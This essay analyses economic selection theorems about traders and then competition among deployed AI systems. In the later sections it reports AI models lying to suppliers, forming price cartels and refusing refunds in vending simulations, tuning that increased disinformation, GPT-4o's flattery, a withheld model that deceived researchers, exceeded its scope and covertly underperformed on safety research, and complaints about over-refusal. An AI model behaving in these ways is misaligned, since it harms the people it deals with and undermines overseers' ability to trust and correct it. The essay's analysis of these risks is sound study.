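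### Two traders and a coin

The theory is clearer for investors, because an investor's future wealth depends only on how much they save and what they bet on. In 1964, Paul Cootner argued that traders who forecast better would accumulate wealth, and that their growing influence would move prices closer to true values.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before each flip, traders can buy tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. One trader correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, and the other believes it is 50%. Both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their consumption adds the same amount of utility. Blume and Easley show that such traders consume a fixed fraction of their wealth in every round and divide the rest between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails.

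If each trader has $100 to invest, the accurate one spends $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and the mistaken one spends $50 on each. Together they spend $110 of their $200 on heads, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket 45 cents.

| Flip | Accurate trader gets | Mistaken trader gets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $109.09 | $90.91 | 1.2 |
| Tails | $88.89 | $111.11 | 0.8 |

Prices change from round to round, but as long as both traders save the same fraction, heads always multiplies the accurate trader's relative wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in its logarithm per round is

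0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0201.

At this rate the accurate trader's relative wealth doubles in about 34 rounds. The rate, 0.0201, is the relative entropy between the truth and the mistaken belief, which measures how far the belief is from the truth.

Luck can hide the accurate trader's advantage for a long time. After 34 rounds, the accurate trader has about a one in four chance of being the poorer of the two, and after 340 rounds the chance is about 3%. A trader with a smaller error falls behind much more slowly. If the mistaken trader believed 59% instead of 50%, the accurate trader's relative wealth would take about 3,300 rounds to double, or more than 800 years at one bet a quarter.

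The price of a heads ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. After each flip, the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as Bayes's rule would change the probabilities of two hypotheses about the coin, so the price approaches 60 cents over many flips.

But selection can't make the price more accurate in the long run than the best trader's belief. Suppose the true probability is 60% and two traders believe 50% and 80%. If the first had twice the wealth of the second, the price would be exactly right. But the second trader's belief is much further from the truth, so that trader loses wealth and the price moves towards 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as the market destroying the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite errors. It finds that the balance can last under some conditions, when some traders adjust their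 beliefs towards the market consensus in a way that isn't fully rational.

### When patience outweighs accuracy

A trader with logarithmic utility saves a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. Suppose the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98. Blume and Easley compare such traders by a survival index, which is the logarithm of the discount factor minus the relative entropy:

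| Trader | ln(discount factor) | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Mistaken | −0.0202 | 0.0201 | −0.0403 |

A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls towards zero. In this example, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by about 0.011 per round in log terms, so it doubles about every 63 rounds. The price of heads settles at 50 cents, which is wrong. To survive, the accurate trader would need a discount factor of at least about 0.96.

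The accurate trader can disappear and still be rational. It consistently prefers to consume more now and less later, and unlike the victim of a money pump, it gets what it prefers.

### Why attitudes to risk can drop out

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) summarizes Blume and Easley's first result, from 1992. If all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the winners need not be the traders with the most accurate predictions.

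A trader who knows the coin's bias and maximizes expected money will spend everything on heads when heads tickets cost 55 cents, so the first tails ruins it. It has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds. Its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and its belief is correct, yet it will almost certainly be ruined before the trader who thinks the coin is fair.

Sandroni showed that when traders choose how much to save and all have the same discount factor, those who make accurate predictions drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this by showing that in markets of a certain kind, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Their theorem assumes that each trader's marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no trader ever bets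 everything on one side. This assumption excludes traders who maximize expected money.

The proof compares the traders' marginal utilities. If traders can buy tickets for every possible sequence of flips, each will buy until the last dollar spent on any sequence is worth the same to them. Dividing one trader's condition by the other's cancels the prices:

m₁/m₂ = K × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × P₂/P₁.

Here m is a trader's marginal utility after t flips, β is its discount factor, P is the probability it originally gave to the flips that happened, and K is a constant. Suppose trader 1 is the mistaken one, both traders have the same discount factor, and 600 of 1,000 flips land heads. The accurate trader gave that sequence more than 500 million times the probability that the mistaken trader did, so m₁/m₂ has risen by the same factor.

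Total resources are bounded, so the accurate trader can consume only so much and m₂ can fall only so far. The ratio can therefore grow without limit only if m₁ does, which means the mistaken trader's consumption approaches zero. The shape of that trader's utility function affects how quickly this happens but can't prevent it.

### Growing economies and missing markets

The theorem depends on bounded resources and on complete markets, in which traders can bet on everything they disagree about.

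If total resources grow without limit, the accurate trader's marginal utility can fall indefinitely, and the shape of the utility function starts to affect which traders survive. By a formula in Blume and Easley's survey, a trader with square-root utility who wrongly believes the coin is fair can outlast an accurate trader with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. This happens if resources grow by more than about 4.1% per round, because the mistaken trader is more willing to give up consumption now for more of it later.

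Missing markets can protect mistaken traders even without growth. In an example from the same survey, two traders buy an asset from a third. The asset doubles their money, but one buyer always expects it to triple. The buyers share a discount factor and a utility function that leads the optimist to save more. They have equal wealth in round 1, but by round 10 the accurate buyer holds 2.5% of their combined wealth. The accurate buyer would like to bet that the asset won't triple, but nobody sells such a bet.

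Governments may have reasons to keep some markets incomplete. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market structures when people hold different beliefs, and describes circumstances that favour restrictions on trading. Any restriction that keeps people from losing their savings on mistaken bets would also weaken selection for accurate beliefs.

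### Noise traders

Noise traders are investors who trade on mistaken beliefs or uninformative signals. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that the unpredictability of such traders can be a risk that deters better-informed investors from betting heavily against them. Noise traders who bear more of this risk can earn higher expected returns. But the model fixes the number of noise traders, so it can't show whether they would survive.

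De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modelled noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and whose trades don't affect prices. In the model, these traders can eventually hold a large share of all wealth with a probability close to one.

Blume and Easley object that this leaves out what would happen as the noise traders became rich. Their trades would then move prices, and rational traders could profit from the mispricing. They also argue that a high average return does not ensure survival. In their counterexample, with numbers chosen for illustration, each trader bets on a separate coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and money on the correct side doubles. An accurate trader with logarithmic utility puts 60% of its money on heads and the rest on tails, and earns 4% per round on average. A noise trader who believes the chance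 of heads is 90% puts 90% on heads and the rest on tails, and earns 16%.

After a typical ten flips, with six heads and four tails, the accurate trader's $100 has become $122 and the noise trader's $100 has become $5.44. (This ignores consumption, which is the same fraction for both.) In a very large group of noise traders, the 0.6% whose coins landed heads all ten times would hold almost half of the group's money. These few keep the average high, but in any group of fixed size their luck eventually runs out. Blume and Easley trace the opposite conclusion to a calculation that lets the number of traders go to infinity before the number of rounds does.

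Their criticism is convincing about the very long run. It is less informative about who holds the money in any particular decade, because a trader with a seriously mistaken belief about a coin can stay ahead of an accurate one for dozens of rounds.

### Which properties of an ideal agent pay

Markets favour a long horizon, in the sense of patience, more clearly than any other property of the ideal agent. If two traders have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, the more patient trader's wealth doubles relative to the other's about every 22 rounds. This also favours accumulating resources, but only by saving what one already has. The models assume that property rights are perfectly enforced, so they are not evidence about whether competition favours seizing other people's resources.

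Markets also favour accurate beliefs when traders can bet against inaccurate ones. Among traders who learn by Bayes's rule and whose starting assumptions allow for the truth, markets favour those with the fewest unknown quantities to estimate, because they learn faster.

The theorems give much less support to the claim that markets select for coherence, because both Sandroni, and Blume and Easley, assume that every trader maximizes expected utility, so the mistaken trader is as coherent as the accurate one. Blume and Easley also prove that any rule for forecasting the next flip from earlier ones fits some consistent set of beliefs, so coherence alone doesn't restrict a trader's forecasts. This resembles Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

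Scott Condie's research, which Blume and Easley summarize, comes closer to a test. Condie studied ambiguity-averse traders, who consider a set of probabilities and choose the portfolio with the best worst case, which violates expected utility theory. If total resources are the same however events turn out, these traders can survive alongside accurate expected-utility maximizers, for instance by declining to bet. If total resources are risky, they vanish when the true probabilities lie well inside their set. Whether the market removes this departure from the ideal agent therefore depends on whether traders can avoid risk by staying out, much as a committee of subagents can avoid some losses by refusing to swap.

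Under the theorem's assumptions, a trader who wants to spend its money on hospitals will do as well as one who wants yachts if they are equally patient and their predictions are equally accurate. We can therefore infer little about an agent's goals from its survival in the market.

Surviving in this market doesn't even require goals. A program that saved 98% of its money each round and always put 60% of its savings on heads would drive out both of the traders in the earlier example, although it has no preferences and no beliefs about coins. It would trade exactly like a patient, accurate trader with logarithmic utility. If the coin's chance of heads fell to 30%, the program would keep putting 60% on heads, while a trader who could learn would adjust. Even the patient trader who thinks the coin is fair would then double its wealth relative to the program's about every seven rounds.

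## Competition among deployed AI systems

The traders in these models bet their own money and keep what they win. An AI product doesn't bet its own money, and the business that uses it keeps any earnings. The company that built the product decides whether to release another version. We therefore can't infer from the theorems about traders which AI systems will become common. The best-known argument about that is based on biology instead.

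In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will produce AI agents that take over human work, deceive people and gain power, whatever their designers want. He compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can also break the law when nobody would notice, so it will do better whenever that helps. Companies that use it will grow, and their rivals will copy them.

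This is a selection argument in which P is selfishness. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps a system spread its own information, often to the detriment of others, even if no intention is involved. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. A system with no goals could do all of this, so the conclusion falls well short of an ideal agent. Hendrycks argues separately for traits that would come closer. He argues that an agent that people find hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, and that an agent that gathers influence and resources will be better at its creator's goals, so more people will adopt it.

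### Variation, retention and differing success

Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection occurs in any population where members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The Price equation implies that the members don't have to be alive.

AI products differ, and Hendrycks expects this to continue because armies, companies and private users want different things. But the products vary less than the number of users suggests, because everyone who uses a given model runs the same parameters. Copies of a model differ only in what people write in their prompts.

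Some products also spread faster than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and displayed pages badly, while Chrome spread.

The doubtful condition for selection is retention, the carrying over of traits from one version to the next. Hendrycks thinks AI meets it easily, because any resemblance between versions is enough and developers reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. He is right, but the effect of selection depends on how close the resemblance is. Winter's bakeries chose their flour afresh every year, so they lost whatever the previous year's competition had favoured. For AI, it matters whether a model's successor inherits its conduct as well as its skill.

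### Rival vending machines

Some of the best evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers demand refunds. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can make deals with one another.

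Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the average balances of recent models that each ran a vending machine alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six Arena games |
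| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. That supplier matched the false price.

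A single lie can be profitable, but the model that earned the most told none. Five models are too few to show whether lying helps overall, since they differ in many other ways. A fair comparison would run the same model with and without a reliable ban on lying.

Price may matter more than either. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. With a single machine, Astra still ends the year about $380 ahead of Sol after fees. But $810 would cover Sol's fees for seven machines, which would end the year with about $101,000 between them if there were seven equally good sites. A buyer with many sites would choose Sol for its low fees and get its lying too. Dishonesty would then spread without being selected for, as floppy ears did in Belyaev's foxes, which were bred for tameness.

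Andon Labs runs finished models and doesn't copy or retrain the winners, so the test itself involves no selection. It is also a simulation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that Opus 5 might behave differently in a live business.

The vending simulations are more informative about retention, meaning whether behaviour persists from one model to its successors. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in the games it describes, Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Two months later, Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's models changed in the other direction, with GPT-6 Sol the first that the testers saw lying to suppliers.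 Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar reversal among earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but Fable 5 then moved back towards their behaviour.

Earnings have been much steadier, with the record balance rising by about $822 a month, close to a straight line. Developers evidently pass on skill from version to version more reliably than conduct, so the transmission term for conduct in the Price equation is large. Even if cartels had won Opus 5 more customers, most of those customers would have moved on to a model that didn't form cartels.

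### What is being selected

Hendrycks refers to agents, designs and ideas more or less interchangeably, but they persist in different ways. In the browser example, Internet Explorer disappeared, but Microsoft survived and now offers Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

A model, meaning one set of parameters, rarely lasts long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 just 42 days after Opus 4.7, according to the dates in *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026). Even a successful model is replaced, because its developer will use the income to build the next one. Competition between companies can therefore favour developers that readily discard their own products, and a product that resisted replacement would be a nuisance to such a developer.

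Companies accumulate more than their models do, because they keep their data, training methods and knowledge of what sold. If long-term planning and gathering resources bring an advantage in this market, companies may gain it through their managers, who already do both, without their models doing either.

Competition can also select among prompts. Suppose a shop uses a model that it can't alter and tries out ten sets of instructions on its customers. One set tells the assistant to say that stock is running low, and sales rise. The shop keeps those instructions, and other shops copy them word for word. Because the copies are exact and a generation may last a day, selection could act much faster on prompts than on models. It can only bring out behaviour that the model is already capable of, but that includes a good deal of deception.

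Users can also become attached to a persona, a model's characteristic manner. A prompt describing that manner can partly reproduce it on a different model, so a persona can persist after the original parameters are no longer used.

What Hendrycks's argument implies about ideal agents depends on which of these units it is about. An ideal agent has its own goals, and self-preservation means preserving whatever has those goals. Selection among companies or prompts therefore gives no direct reason to expect the model itself to want to continue existing.

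### Breeders and buyers

People choose which AI systems to copy, so the process looks more like livestock breeding than natural selection. A wild animal that doesn't look after itself leaves fewer descendants, but a farm animal's numbers depend on whether people want it, and cattle far outnumber wolves. If AI development works the same way, competition should favour systems that are useful and easy to direct, and developers can remove dangerous ones. Hendrycks himself recommends culling unsafe agents.

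The analogy also weakens his argument that highly capable AIs would gain little from cooperating with people, even though people can return the favour. As long as people do the buying, they have a great deal to offer, because their purchases determine which systems get copied.

There are good replies to this. Breeders can select only for traits they notice, and Hendrycks lists *appearing* useful as a trait that helps an AI spread, separate from being useful. If training rewards an AI for answers its rater believes, and the AI knows more than the rater, some of the rewarded answers will be false.

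Rival companies each choose their own AI systems, so no one controls the selection as a breeder would. A company that selects for something its customers won't pay for may lose them to one that doesn't. The companies' choices can then add up to a result that none of them wanted. People may also make fewer of these choices over time. Hendrycks expects companies to hand more decisions to AIs, including how to develop the next AIs, because doing so is efficient. He grants that people might always control which AIs succeed, but thinks this is unlikely by default.

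The Price equation has no term for who does the choosing, so it applies equally to natural selection, selective breeding and market competition. But which traits spread depends on who chooses. If customers choose among AI systems, a trait becomes more common to the extent that they reward it, knowingly or not. Competition is therefore more likely to favor a pleasing manner than a drive to survive.

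### Agents or services

What customers reward depends partly on whether they want systems that act by themselves. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers will want them. A "tool AI" only makes predictions or recommendations, and people approve and carry out every action. An "agent AI" acts on its own and learns how to learn. Gwern claims that agents will be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable, so confining AI to advice won't last as a safety measure. The delay alone can make a tool AI less useful. If the hospital robot had to wait 20 seconds for a dispatcher to approve each of 30 turns, every trip would take ten minutes longer.

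In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objects that people who study very advanced AI usually picture a single mind that pursues its own utility, an idea taken from idealized models of human decision makers. He instead describes AI as a growing collection of services produced by research and development, in which agents are one kind of product among many. A hospital could automate its deliveries by buying one service that forecasts crowded corridors, another that plans routes and a third that steers, without owning any system that has a goal for the hospital as a whole.

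Gwern was right that buyers want systems that act. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates a turning point to November 2025, when new models made coding agents reliable enough for daily use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents its September 2026 model as the best in the world at operating a computer and as something customers can delegate work to. Anthropic explained that it experimented with an AI shopkeeper because the economic usefulness of models is limited by how long they can work without help. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the simplest explanation for why companies build agents, which is that their users want them.

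The jobs in OpenAI's announcement are filling in a tax form, updating customer records, looking for a flat and making an appointment at the vehicle licensing office. The user sets the goal of each job, and each job has a definite end. Such products are agents in Gwern's sense but are still close to Drexler's bounded services. Customers are paying for agents that pursue a given goal for the length of a task.

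Some customers probably want more open-ended systems too. Someone who wants a system to make money for them by whatever means it can find can't buy that as a list of separate services. Hendrycks expects companies to replace detailed requests with ones like "find new ways to make money", and to hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The vending test is a small version of that job. The owner still supplies the goal, but the system has far more choice about how to reach it, and the owner may not learn what it did.

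### Tuning models to win

Unlike the vending test, the experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed the models according to how well they competed. El and Zou optimized language models to succeed with simulated audiences in three settings and measured the effect on the models' conduct.

| Setting | Gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
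| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. An instruction in the prompt doesn't change which outputs the audience prefers, and those preferences determined how the models changed.

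The percentages are relative, so they don't show how common the misconduct was. If two posts in a hundred had contained disinformation before the tuning, about six in a hundred would have afterwards. For each 1% gain in success, deceptive marketing rose by about 2%, election disinformation by about 5% and social media disinformation by about 25%.

These results support the claim that competition for approval can make a model less honest, but they don't establish that dishonesty won the approval. Vivid writing might have won it, with invented details as a by-product. To help find out, researchers could remove the deceptive messages and check whether the rest still won as often. If they did, companies could filter out deception without losing many sales. Otherwise, a company that filtered would lose sales to one that didn't.

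Real audiences can also discover deception later. Suppose a deceptive sales assistant makes a shop grow 6% a year faster than its rivals, but the shop loses half its customers in any year they discover the deception. In the long run, the shop will outgrow its rivals only if the chance of discovery is below about 8% a year. Hendrycks's agent that tries not to get caught has an advantage only where detection is rare or does little damage, so laws and consumer reviews affect which agents are selected.

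### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Something similar had already happened to a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it had liked it, and OpenAI released it.

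Buyers' choices influenced this process twice, first through the ratings that shaped the model and then through the trial used to approve it, and both times they favoured flattery. Complaints and bad publicity corrected the mistake quickly, but only because the flattery was so obvious that people joked about it, and a milder version might have gone uncorrected.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as the loss of a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and some users campaigned for months to keep it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

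Hendrycks suggests that an AI could improve its chances of survival by making people depend on it. Training gave GPT-4o a warm manner, some people became attached to the model, and their attachment kept it in use for about six more months. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about, but from outside the result is hard to distinguish from successful self-preservation. Survival alone therefore doesn't show that a system has a drive to survive. The absence of such a drive isn't very reassuring either, because a harmful model could last just as long if enough people were fond of it.

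The protection was also weak in this episode. A small, devoted group could delay the company's decision to move its users to newer models but couldn't reverse it.

### Selecting for safety

Developers can also select against a model before it reaches any buyer. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, an ability buyers had been paying for.

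Culling of this kind can be very effective. Suppose 20% of a company's candidate models deceive people, and its tests reject 90% of the deceptive models and none of the others. Deceptive models would then make up about 2% of its releases. If the tests caught only 10% of them, the figure would be about 18%. A good test acts faster than any market pressure discussed so far, but the deceptive models that get through will be the ones best at passing it.

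Developers have commercial as well as ethical reasons to build agents that stay within their authorized scope. A customer who delegates work to an agent doesn't want it to ignore instructions or open other applications without permission. OpenAI uses staying within scope as a selling point for GPT-6 Astra, which it calls its most aligned model. In a test of whether a model would exceed its authorized scope when given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

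Buyers have much less reason to object when the harm falls on someone else. When a vending business's AI invents a rival quote, the owner gains and the supplier loses. The supplier can refuse to deal with the business but has no say in which model it uses. For harms like these, selection for safety depends on developers or the law.

Even when buyers bear the harm, competition can discourage it only if they can see it. The 0% in OpenAI's announcement gave buyers no information about the covert underperformance on safety research that the company found in the same model two months later. Maier complains that companies publish comparisons that outsiders can't check, and that a seller can lower the quality of a hosted model using a control that customers can't see.

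Customers also sometimes complain that models are too cautious. In April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals, more than in any earlier month on record. Some of those refusals were presumably mistakes that any sensible developer would correct. But a customer sees a refusal at once and may never learn of a harm it prevented, so complaints will tend to make models more permissive.

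OpenAI was also in a good position to give up a release. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two cheaper models the week before, so its customers had something new to buy, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with an ageing product and a rival just ahead of it would lose more by shelving its best model. Hendrycks's main proposal addresses this situation by having companies and countries cooperate to reduce competitive pressure, so that a developer can reject an unsafe system without losing its customers to a rival that would release one.
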